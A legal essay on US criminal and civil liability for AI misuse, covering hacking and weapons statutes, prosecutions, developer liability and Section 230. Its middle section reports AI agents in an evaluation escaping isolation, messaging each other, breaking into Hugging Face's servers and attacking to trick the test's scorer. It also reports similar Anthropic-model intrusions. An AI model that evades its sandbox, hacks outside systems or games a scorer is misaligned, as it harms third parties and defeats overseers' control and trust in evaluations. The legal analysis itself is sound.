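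A criminal statute must also give fair notice of what it forbids, and courts may not extend it to conduct that its words do not fairly cover. The classic example is *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), which involved a technology that was then new. Prosecutors used a 1919 law on stolen motor vehicles against a man who had a stolen aeroplane flown from Illinois to Oklahoma. The law covered cars, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An aeroplane arguably fits those words, but the Court overturned the conviction because most people would take "vehicle" to mean something that moves on land. Congress added aircraft to the law in 1945. A legislature can close such a gap only for future conduct, because the Constitution bars it from punishing conduct that was lawful at the time.

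### The offences that already apply

Most crimes require both a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, explains that most ordinary federal crimes require a person to act "knowingly". This means the person is aware of the facts that make the conduct criminal, even if they don't know it is illegal. Some crimes require more, such as a specific intent to cause harm.

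The main federal offences that could apply to someone who uses AI to do harm are these (all in title 18 of the U.S. Code except the last):

| Offence | What the person does | State of mind | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer intrusion, § 1030(a)(2) | Accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information | Intends the unauthorised access | 1 year for a first offence, or 5 if done for profit or to further another crime |
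| Computer damage, § 1030(a)(5)(A) | Sends code or commands that damage a computer | Sends them knowingly and intends the damage | Usually 10 years for a first offence with serious losses |
| Biological weapons, § 175 | Develops, makes, acquires or keeps a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon | Knowledge | Life |
| Chemical weapons, § 229 | Develops, makes, acquires, keeps or uses a chemical weapon | Knowledge | Any term of years, or life or the death penalty if someone dies |
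| Weapons instruction, § 842(p) | Teaches or distributes information on making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction | Intends it to further a federal crime of violence, or knows that the recipient does | 20 years |
| Material support, § 2339A | Provides money, goods, training or expert advice | Knows or intends that it will help someone prepare or commit a listed crime, such as a bombing | 15 years, or life if someone dies |
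| Wire fraud, § 1343 | Uses interstate communications in a scheme to cheat people of money or property | Intends to defraud | 20 years, or 30 if it affects a bank |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, 47 U.S.C. § 223(h) | Publishes an intimate image of an identifiable person, real or AI-made, without consent | Knowledge | 2 years, or 3 if the victim is a child |

Section 1030 is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law. It covers any computer connected to the internet. *Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2023), a primer for Congress, calls the intent requirement for computer intrusion a low bar. Prosecutors must show that the defendant meant to get in without permission, but not that they meant to take anything. Reading data on a screen counts as obtaining it.

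The harder question is often what "authorisation" means. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer searched a licence-plate database for personal profit, although his department allowed him to use it only for police work. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken the hacking law, because he was entitled to use the database for some purposes. By the same reasoning, a paying customer who asks a chatbot for help that its usage policy forbids is probably not hacking the chatbot. It is less clear whether a jailbreak would count as breaking into an off-limits part of the system.

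Under the two weapons statutes, a crime depends mainly on a physical object and its purpose. A laboratory may keep a dangerous pathogen for vaccine research, but the same vial becomes a biological weapon if its owner means to use it as one. Section 175 also has a lesser offence, punishable by up to 10 years in prison, for knowingly possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. Neither statute makes it a crime just to know how to make a weapon.

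Section 842(p) comes closest to covering the information itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) recounts its history. Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, someone posted a recipe for a similar bomb on the internet. The Senate soon voted to criminalise such instructions, but some lawyers doubted that the ban was constitutional, and one senator pointed out that explosives companies teach the same skills for legitimate reasons. Congress first asked the Justice Department to study the problem, then passed the law in 1999 after the study found gaps in the existing offences. The final version handles dual use by making the crime depend on the teacher's state of mind, so a mining instructor can lawfully give a lesson that would be a crime if a terrorist gave it.

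In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), an immigration case, the Supreme Court narrowed section 842(p) by striking down the broader half of the federal definition of a "crime of violence" as too vague. The surviving half requires the use, attempted use or threat of physical force as an element of the crime. Section 842(p) probably still covers someone who teaches another person to release a toxin in a crowd. It is less certain to cover someone who teaches another person only to make and store the toxin.

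The TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, contains the only offence in the table that Congress wrote with AI in mind. The offence covers "digital forgeries", which are fake intimate images that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. When the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it.

### What prosecutors have charged so far

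The best-known prosecutions mostly involve fraud and fake images, and prosecutors have usually relied on laws older than generative AI. In November 2023 a federal judge in North Carolina sentenced a child psychiatrist to 40 years for offences that included using an AI application to turn ordinary photographs of children into sexual ones. In September 2024 federal prosecutors in New York charged a musician with wire fraud for generating hundreds of thousands of songs with AI and using automated accounts to play them, which earned him more than $10 million in royalties. He later pleaded guilty.

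Federal prosecutors in Ohio used the TAKE IT DOWN Act and an older cyberstalking law to prosecute a man who had made AI sexual images of women he was harassing. He pleaded guilty in 2026.

Other prosecutions have failed. Before New Hampshire's 2024 presidential primary, a political consultant named Steve Kramer sent voters a recorded call that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting. Kramer admitted arranging the call, but in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of every state charge of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. The defence had argued that the primary was not a real election because the national party had not approved it. The dispute was about the ordinary elements of the offences, so a special law on AI voices might have made no difference. The Federal Communications Commission separately fined Kramer $6 million for falsifying the caller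 ID.

In 2024, federal prosecutors in Wisconsin charged a man with producing, distributing and possessing obscene AI-generated images of children, and with sending such material to a minor. A judge dismissed the possession charge in 2025 because the Constitution protects having obscene material at home when it shows no real child. The other charges stood, and the government appealed the dismissal.

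The closest case to an AI system helping with weapons is the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025. According to the FBI, the bomber, who died in the blast, had used an AI chat program to research explosives. Prosecutors charged a second man with material support under section 2339A for supplying him with chemicals, but that man died in custody the next month, before trial. The charge concerned the chemicals, though the chatbot records helped to show what the bomber was planning.

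### A user asks for weapons help, is refused and stops

A person almost certainly commits no federal crime if they ask a chatbot how to grow a dangerous bacterium and spread it in a railway station, the chatbot refuses, and they do nothing more.

He has no biological agent, so he has not completed the offence in section 175. The section also punishes attempts, but federal courts generally require both an intention to commit the crime and a "substantial step" towards it. That step must go beyond preparation and strongly confirm the intention. A single question does not meet this test, because a novelist, a worried commuter or a nursing student could ask it as easily as a terrorist.

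The related offences don't fit either. Section 842(p) punishes the person who teaches, so it doesn't cover someone who asks. Conspiracy requires an agreement with at least one other person, and federal solicitation requires an effort to persuade "another person" to commit a violent felony, so neither applies to a request made to a chatbot, which is not a person. If the man had asked a human chemist the same question and asked the chemist to join him, he might have committed a crime even if the chemist refused.

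The refusal doesn't protect him, because someone can be guilty of an attempt that was bound to fail, such as trying to buy a toxin from an undercover police officer. If the man goes on to order laboratory equipment and a starter culture, a prosecutor could treat the order as the substantial step and use the chat to prove his purpose, even if the chat was not itself a crime.

The result would probably be the same if the model had answered, because section 175 does not punish knowledge alone. Congress could criminalize earlier steps, as other countries have for some crimes. Japan, for example, makes it a crime to create a computer virus for use against others. In October 2024 a Tokyo court convicted a man with no technical training who had used generative AI to write ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. He received a suspended three-year sentence, although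 nobody had used the program in an attack. Under American law, prosecutors would have had to show an attempt to damage someone's computer, or a conspiracy to do so.

If asking an AI system a dangerous question were a crime, the law would need a way to distinguish a terrorist from a nursing student, and a court would want evidence beyond the question itself. The law might also punish speech that the Constitution protects. When someone has only asked a question, closing the account or alerting the police is more proportionate than prosecution, and a company can do either without a new criminal law.

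### A user sends an agent to break into a network

Suppose a woman gives an AI agent the address of a hospital's network and tells it to get in and copy the patient records. The agent finds a flaw, writes the code to exploit it and sends her the files, so she never connects to the network herself.

This is the easiest of the three cases. She intended to access the computers without permission, and she obtained information, so she has violated section 1030(a)(2). The agent is her tool, as a password-guessing program would be. If her lawyer argues that the software chose every step, prosecutors can use another section of title 18, which punishes anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a crime if that person did it directly. That section doesn't require a human accomplice. If she sells the records or uses them for blackmail, the maximum sentence rises.

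The legal outcome changes little if the agent fails, because the hacking law covers attempts and launching a capable agent at a named target goes well beyond preparation. If the model refuses her first instruction, the case looks more like the question about the bacterium, though here she has chosen a target and told a machine to attack it.

Intent is harder to prove when an instruction is vague, such as "get me the hospital's patient list, I don't care how". But courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge when someone believes a fact is very likely true and takes active steps to avoid confirming it. Giving that instruction to a tool known for breaking into networks would help to prove deliberate ignorance. A request to "find me a list of local clinics" would not, even if the agent broke into something to fulfil it.

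The hospital could lawfully hire a security firm to send the same agent against the same network, because the firm would have the hospital's authorisation. Since 2022, the Justice Department has also told its prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research, but a later attorney general could withdraw that policy. The law on deliberate attacks is therefore much the same for AI agents as for other hacking tools.

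### An agent breaks in although nobody told it to

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, in the best-documented intrusion that no human ordered. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face published its own account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written before anyone had identified the source.

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which a model must exploit flaws in practice software to retrieve a hidden answer. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, which ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they used a shared software server to leave one another messages and reach the internet. On July 10, an agent found Hugging Face passwords exposed online. Over the next few days, agents used these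 passwords and previously unknown software flaws to run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's internal messaging system.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16. It had recorded more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, found no tampering with the public models it hosts, and reported the matter to law enforcement. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

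The agents had no use for Hugging Face's data beyond the test, and they already had a way to produce the answers. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. In OpenAI's version of the test, the scorer did not make the check that the agents were trying to get around.

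If a person had knowingly done all this, the law would be simple. Alston & Bird (2026), an American law firm, and Mishcon de Reya, a British one, both see it as the kind of conduct the hacking law prohibits. But an agent cannot be a defendant, because criminal statutes apply to people and organisations. The agents' written reasoning included the remark "This is arguably unauthorized", which would be damaging evidence against a human hacker, but there is no settled rule for attributing that thought to anyone at OpenAI.

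*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) argues that prosecutors might not need to prove that anyone intended the attack. It cites section 1030(a)(5)(B), which punishes a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and thereby "recklessly causes damage". Recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious and unjustified risk. The paper argues that a company may have done this if it turned off a model's safeguards, asked the model to exploit software and left it a route to outside networks.

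The provision requires only recklessness about the damage, but the access must be intentional. Even the lowest tier of the damage offence, which applies without any fault about the damage, requires intentional access. That is difficult to show here, because OpenAI intended its agents to attack practice software and had tried, not very successfully, to keep them away from everyone else's computers.

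The precedents in *AI Gone Rogue* have the same limitation. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program had spread across university and military computers and crashed many of them. He had not meant to crash them, but he had designed the program to get into computers he had no permission to use. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a car owner sued over a software update that Porsche had deliberately sent and that had damaged the car, and the judge let the claim go ahead. In both cases someone chose to access the computers and caused more damage than expected, whereas nobody at OpenAI is known to have chosen to access Hugging Face.

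Prosecutors could try to show that OpenAI's staff knew more than the company admits. In late May, a team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and responders traced it to agents moving through the network, but on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity knocked the shared server offline. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests, and within days the agents were back on the internet.

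OpenAI says the managers who handled the July problem did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. The warnings are decent evidence that the company ignored a risk of escape, but weak evidence that anyone intended a break-in at another company, because the warnings known to have reached staff before July 8 concerned OpenAI's own systems and its agents' access to the internet.

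After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own test records and found similar incidents, in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. Two of them had not noticed. Anthropic blamed a configuration error that left the test environments connected to the internet, although staff had told the models they had no internet access. That makes criminal intent even harder to find, though a jury might question why nobody had checked the connection.

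An ordinary user would have much the same defence as the two companies. If a shopkeeper asks an agent to compare suppliers' prices and it logs in to a supplier's private system with a stolen password, the shopkeeper did not intend the intrusion. But the defence would weaken quickly if the shopkeeper saw in the activity log what the agent was doing and let it continue. A prosecutor could then argue that any access after that point was intentional.

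### Offenders in other countries

American hacking law applies to conduct outside the United States. In *United States v. Ivanov* (2001), a federal court in Connecticut let prosecutors charge a man accused of hacking from Russia, because the computers he allegedly entered were in Connecticut. The judge also found clear evidence that Congress meant the law to apply abroad.

The practical problem is bringing the defendant to court. Berris notes that the United States has no extradition treaty with some countries, including Russia. Prosecutors caught Peter Levashov, a Russian who ran networks of hijacked computers, only because he went on holiday to Spain, where the police arrested him. When prosecutors cannot reach a suspect, they can sometimes seize the money, as they did in 2021 with part of the ransom Colonial Pipeline paid to hackers.

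AI could make this problem worse. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool to target about 30 organisations worldwide and automate most of the operation. Any hackers who broke into American networks this way had already violated the CFAA. Another statute would not bring them to court, because a government that sponsors hackers is unlikely to hand them over. Cutting off their accounts works faster, at least while they depend on a model someone else controls.

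### Would new crimes or longer sentences help?

A common objection to AI-specific crimes is that the law should punish the harm, whatever the tool. Fraud is the same crime whether the thief uses a letter, a telephone or a cloned voice. A law tied to a particular technology also becomes outdated and leads to disputes over what counts as AI. The musician's case and the hospital example support this view, since older offences readily cover both.

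Sometimes AI creates a harm that older laws did not describe. Laws against sharing someone's private photographs did not clearly apply to fake ones, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act fixed that by defining the forged image and the act of publishing it. The act is a good model for a new offence because it is narrow enough that merely making a realistic fake image is not a crime.

Selling AI hacking agents to criminals might be another gap in the law. Berris describes a similar problem with botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals rent out. Undercover investigators found a seller offering access to thousands of infected machines, but prosecutors could not bring charges because they could not tell whether he had built the network or was only reselling it. Sellers of this kind may not know or care what their customers plan to do, which makes conspiracy hard to prove. Someone who modified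 an open-weight model to attack networks and rented it out without asking questions could be hard to prosecute for the same reason. Congress could make it a crime to sell such a service knowing that its main use is illegal.

A broader ban on running models without safeguards would be a mistake, because a badly drafted offence could have criminalised the people who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. The company's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked them because the records were full of real attack code. They then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which they ran on their own machines.

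Longer sentences for crimes committed with AI are the most popular proposal and the least convincing. In February 2024 Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, said that AI, like a gun, can make a crime more dangerous, and told prosecutors to seek harsher sentences where AI had made an offence worse. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn introduced in November 2025, would raise the maximum penalties for money laundering and several kinds of fraud when the offender used AI.

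Federal sentencing guidelines already address the argument for punishing fraud more severely when it involves AI, which is that AI lets one person cheat thousands of victims cheaply. The guidelines call for more prison time as the losses and the number of victims grow, and they add more for "sophisticated means". A separate increase for AI would therefore make the most difference where AI did not add to the harm, for example when a fraudster used a chatbot to correct the spelling in a letter. Wire fraud also already carries up to 20 years in prison, and raising the maximum to 30 is unlikely to deter someone who does not expect to be caught.

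The strongest case for a new crime is for running AI agents recklessly. In discussing Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, the law firm Mishcon de Reya asks whether it should be an offence to recklessly or negligently release a system capable of real cyber harm. American law has the same gap if section 1030(a)(5)(B) requires intentional access, as its wording suggests. Congress could make it a crime to run an agent while consciously ignoring a serious risk that it will break into other people's computers, if it then does so. The offence would not need to mention AI, since a self-spreading program that escaped from a laboratory could do the same damage.

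Experience with other dangerous products suggests that convictions would be rare. Just Security recounts how Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three people died in a fire in one of its Pinto cars. Prosecutors argued that executives knew the fuel tank was flawed and decided that fixing it cost too much, but the jury acquitted the company. When a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and instead charged the backup driver, who had been watching a video. The equivalent at an AI company might be an on-call employee who looked at an alert and let the test continue. Congress could reduce the risk of prosecuting such employees by limiting the offence to people with the authority to set a test's safeguards or to stop it.

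A recklessness offence could also discourage companies from reporting accidents. OpenAI published a long account of its mistakes, and Anthropic found two of its three intrusions before the victims did. Lawyers would advise companies to disclose much less if each admission could become evidence in a criminal trial. Congress could offer leniency to companies that report an intrusion promptly, but a company with good lawyers might then run a reckless test, expecting a quick report to earn it leniency. Cohen and colleagues already advise companies to record who approved each reduction in safeguards and what risks they considered. That record could help a careful company defend itself against a charge of recklessness, but it could also help convict a company that wrote down the risk and went ahead anyway.

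## When are developers and deployers liable for what their users do?

American law rarely holds a company criminally liable when a customer misuses its product. Prosecutors usually have to prove that someone at the company intended the crime to succeed, and selling a general-purpose model while knowing that some people will abuse it does not prove that intent. Civil liability, where an injured person sues for money, requires less. By September 2026, OpenAI alone faced more than 50 consumer-harm and wrongful-death suits (Dupré 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). Judges have only begun to decide what a chatbot's maker owes to the people its users hurt.

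### When does helping become a crime?

Section 2 of title 18 treats anyone who aids or abets a federal crime as if they had committed it. The helper must do something to further the crime and must intend it to succeed. A company that deals with an attacker only through its standard terms of service has not agreed to commit a crime with him, so it is not part of a conspiracy.

Two Supreme Court cases about suppliers show what a prosecutor must prove beyond the supplier's knowledge of a customer's crime. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Court refused to treat people who sold sugar, yeast and cans to illegal distillers as members of the distillers' conspiracy. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), it upheld the conviction of a mail-order pharmacy that sold a small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 morphine tablets a month, when an average doctor needed no more than 400 weaker ones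 a year. The pharmacy gave him discounts on his largest orders and kept selling after the Bureau of Narcotics warned that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source. The Court also stressed that morphine, unlike sugar, is a restricted and dangerous product.

An ordinary chatbot is more like the sugar, while a version without cyber safeguards is closer to the morphine, particularly if the seller keeps promoting it to a customer after a warning.

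The rule on deliberate ignorance covers companies as well as users, but it is unclear how it applies to automated monitoring. In *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), a civil case about fraudulent investment adverts on Facebook, Meta pointed out that software, not a person, had reviewed the adverts. The judge called this "confounding" because Meta had chosen to use the software. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, criticises the judge for not addressing when a machine "knows" something. Even where deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge, a prosecutor must prove that the defendant intended to help.

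A corporation is criminally liable for crimes its employees commit in the course of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. The Supreme Court accepted this rule in 1909. If a salesperson knowingly sold a hacking model to a ransomware gang to meet a sales target, the developer could be guilty even though its policies forbade the sale. The rule does not by itself make a developer liable for what its model does, because a model is not an employee.

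Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is testing that limit with a criminal investigation of OpenAI, announced in April 2026, over a shooting at Florida State University a year earlier (Caputo 2026, *Uthmeier investigating whether ChatGPT is criminally liable for FSU shooting*). Prothom Alo's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* reports the state's evidence that the gunman had asked ChatGPT which weapon and ammunition to use, and when and where he could hurt the most people. Florida law treats anyone who "aids, abets or counsels" a crime as a principal. According to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role*, Uthmeier said his prosecutors would bring a murder charge against a person who had given the same answers.

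No person gave the answers. To convict OpenAI under the usual rules, Florida would need to show that an employee knew of the plan and meant to help, and nothing public suggests that one did. OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT gave general, factual answers based on widely available information, according to The Next Web, which also reports that no established precedent covers criminal liability for a model's responses. In September Uthmeier proposed criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). The proposal suggests that existing law does not clearly cover the case, though he may simply want heavier penalties.

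### Why knowledge of misuse is usually not enough

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. A federal statute lets victims of terrorism sue anyone who knowingly gives the attackers substantial assistance. The family said the companies knew the group recruited and raised money on their platforms and had failed to remove the group. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It defined aiding and abetting as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", as quoted in Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). The companies had treated the group's supporters like their billion other users and at most "stood back and watched".

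The Court applied the same ideas to physical goods in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico accused American gun makers of assisting dealers who sold to drug cartels. A 2005 statute protects gun makers from most suits over criminal misuse, so Mexico had to show that the makers were accomplices in illegal sales. Justice Kagan's opinion for a unanimous Court (excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025) accepted that some such sales happen and that the makers know it. That knowledge was not enough, because Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the makers assisted, and the makers sold through independent distributors on the same terms to everyone. An ordinary merchant becomes liable only by taking steps to promote the crime, and failing to prevent it rarely counts unless another law imposes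 a duty to act.

A developer of a general-purpose model can rely on both rulings, but a chatbot can give an attacker more substantial assistance than a social network does. In *Taamneh* the Court noted that nobody had accused the platforms of encouraging or advising the terrorists, whereas a model that answers a would-be attacker's questions gives advice tailored to that person. Prosecutors and most plaintiffs who allege aiding and abetting would still have to prove the company's intent.

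Two rulings in 2026 made secondary liability harder still to establish:

- In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music* (March), record companies had won a $1 billion verdict against an internet provider that kept serving customers after repeated notices that they were downloading music illegally. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that the Court reversed because the provider had not intended the infringement. A provider is liable only if it encourages infringement or offers a service tailored to it.
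- In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), decided in June, members of a persecuted religious group alleged that Cisco had developed surveillance technology that helped China to find them. The Court held that the federal law on torture creates no civil liability for aiding and abetting because it does not mention it, and that creating new rights to sue is a job for Congress.

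*Cox* concerns copyright, so it does not bind a court hearing a case about a cyberattack, but it is the closest recent example of a company that knew which customers were breaking the law and kept serving them. *Cisco* may matter more for hacking, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a victim sue "the violator" and does not mention helpers. The Act also expressly bars suits under it for negligent software design. A hacked hospital that wants damages from a developer will therefore probably have to rely on state law. Prosecutors can still charge helpers under section 2 of title 18, which applies to every federal crime.

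### Negligence and the duty to warn

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the injury. The main dispute in the lawsuits against OpenAI over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, is whether the company owed such a duty. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed two relatives at home and six people at a school, then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after she described gun violence, but she opened another (Weichel 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The province, which is also suing, alleges that staff recommended telling the police and OpenAI's leaders refused, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

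American courts ordinarily do not require anyone to protect strangers from a third person. The main exception is a special relationship. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. OpenAI denies that it has the same duty as a therapist whose patient threatens a "readily identifiable person" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026). Unlike OpenAI, which has an enormous number of users, a therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge threats. But OpenAI's staff had read enough of the conversations of the user in the Tumbler Ridge case to ban her and discuss calling the police.

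The plaintiffs have a better argument if they can blame OpenAI for what ChatGPT did, not only for OpenAI's own silence. A company can be liable for harm that its own careless conduct helped cause, even if it has no special relationship with the victim, and the judge in *Bouck* let a negligence claim proceed on that basis. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those figures help OpenAI's defense, but they matter little if a few harmful answers got through.

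OpenAI has also argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. Its motions to dismiss were still undecided in early December. The plaintiffs want damages and an order requiring OpenAI to adopt rules for referring users to the police (Insurance Journal 2026). A judge who granted that order would be imposing on one company the kind of rule that legislatures normally write for an industry.

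### Did the company cause the harm?

A careless company is liable only if its carelessness caused the injury. The plaintiff must first show that the harm would not have happened otherwise. In the Tumbler Ridge case, that means asking what the police would have done with a report eight months before the attack. OpenAI also claims that Van Rootselaar disliked a later version of ChatGPT, announced that she would switch to other AI tools, and cut her use by more than 90%, according to *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), an account of the filing by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家.

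In a cyber or biological case, the developer would argue that the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. It would use evidence like Anthropic's June tests, which found that rival models could reproduce the Fable 5 bypass results. Each release of a capable open-weight model strengthens this defence for other developers.

An attacker's decision to commit a crime can also make it harder to hold a developer liable. Courts once commonly held that a deliberate crime broke the chain of causation between an earlier careless act and the injury. Most now ask whether the crime was foreseeable, and a company cannot escape liability on this ground if the danger of that crime is what made its conduct careless. A developer whose own safety report warns of ransomware would struggle to call a ransomware attack unforeseeable. A particular user's plan may be harder to foresee. In a widow's suit over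 the Florida State shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman intended (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

In many states, a negligent company does not have to compensate strangers for purely financial losses. After a cyberattack on a hospital, a patient injured during the outage could therefore have a stronger claim than the hospital has for a week's lost income.

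### Is a chatbot a product?

Product liability lets a plaintiff win without proving carelessness if a defective product caused an injury. To decide whether a design is defective, courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer at an acceptable cost. For a model, the alternative might be a stronger classifier or a check on customers' identities.

Courts have traditionally treated information differently from products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on a book to identify wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the book's ideas, but suggested that faulty software might be different. A chatbot's answer about mushrooms resembles the book, but the system that controls whether the chatbot answers is more like software.

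The leading AI case on this is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by a mother whose 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida denied most of the defendants' motions to dismiss. The Center for Humane Technology, which backed the mother, noted that the ruling let her proceed against the company, its founders and Google. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no verdict or appellate ruling.

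### Does Section 230 protect a model's own output?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a bomb recipe on Facebook, a victim generally cannot sue Meta for publishing it. The protection does not cover content that the service helped to create.

Most chatbot answers seem to fail that test, because the model composes them. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a member of Congress, agrees that the law does not protect such answers, according to Reason. Justice Gorsuch suggested something similar at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, as GZERO Media recounts. The law firm Crowell & Moring makes the opposite case, citing earlier rulings that protected algorithms because they were neutral about content. A lawyer quoted by Fortune (2025) also expected courts to extend the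 protection as far as they could.

Two decisions by the same judge on the same day in March 2026 show where Section 230's protection may end. Both suits concerned adverts for fraudulent investments on Meta's platforms. In *Suddeth*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the adverts, and the judge held that Section 230 barred the claim. In *Bouck*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's generative AI had written some of the false text and made images, and the judge refused to apply Section 230 at that stage. The *Bouck* plaintiffs still lost in June. Because they argued that Meta had helped make the false statements, their case amounted to one for securities fraud, and federal law bars such class actions under state law.

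In July a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google for defamation over false accusations generated by its chatbot, Claims Journal (2026) reports. Lawsuits over sexual images made by xAI's Grok are at an earlier stage, and the company is trying to move a proposed class action from California to Texas (KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*). In both kinds of case the output itself is the injury, so causation is much simpler than when a user commits a violent crime using a chatbot's answer.

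Section 230 offers no defence to a federal prosecution, but it can block a state one. If Florida charged OpenAI, the outcome could also depend on who created ChatGPT's answers.

### One ransomware attack, four companies

Suppose a man uses a model to write ransomware and locks a hospital's computers for a week. A patient dies because the ambulance has to go to another hospital. The man has committed a federal crime no matter how he got the software, but he probably cannot pay for the damage, so the hospital and the patient's family look for a company to sue.

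Prosecutors and the victim's family have a weak case against the developer if the attacker used a closed model with good monitoring. Suppose the safeguards blocked his direct requests, he disguised the work as a series of harmless programming tasks, and the developer closed his account two days later. Prosecutors would have no evidence that the developer wanted the attack, and in a negligence suit the developer could show that it took care. The family might do better with a product claim, but they would need to identify a safer design that would have caught him without blocking ordinary programmers.

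Now suppose staff had flagged the account a month earlier, when he named the hospital as his target, and a manager kept it open because he was paying for an expensive plan. The negligence claim becomes strong, because the company foresaw this attack and could have cut off his access in minutes. Criminal liability is possible but doubtful. Unlike the platforms in *Taamneh*, the manager knew about a specific crime, but *Cox* suggests that continuing to serve a known offender does not prove intent. If the manager had also offered him a discount for heavier use, a prosecutor could cite *Direct Sales*. OpenAI's position in Tumbler Ridge is better than this manager's, because it did ban the account. A closer match is a California suit in which a woman alleges that OpenAI failed to act on repeated warnings about her former partner (eWEEK's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions*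 (2026)).

A business that builds on another company's model can be the main defendant. For example, a start-up might offer a "security testing" agent that runs on the developer's interface, without checking who its customers are, and tell the model to assume that every target has consented. If an attacker used the agent to harm a family, the family would sue the start-up first, because it chose those settings and dealt with him. The start-up might also be prosecuted if it knew what he was doing and encouraged him. The model's developer would rely on the rule that a supplier of a sound component is not liable for someone else's defective product unless it took a substantial part in the product's design. That defence would be weaker if the developer's engineers had helped to build the agent or the developer had ignored signs of abuse in the traffic. The two companies can agree by contract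 on who pays, but their agreement doesn't bind the family.

Victims would find it hardest to win compensation after an open-weight release. The developer publishes a model with safeguards, a stranger removes them and rents out the modified model, and one of the stranger's customers uses it in an attack. The stranger is the obvious defendant but may be anonymous or abroad. The original developer never dealt with the attacker and could not have cut off his access. It would argue that someone had substantially altered its product, which is a complete defence in some states and a weaker one in states that ask whether the alteration was foreseeable. Removing safeguards from open weights is very foreseeable. Courts may also hesitate to apply product liability to something given away.

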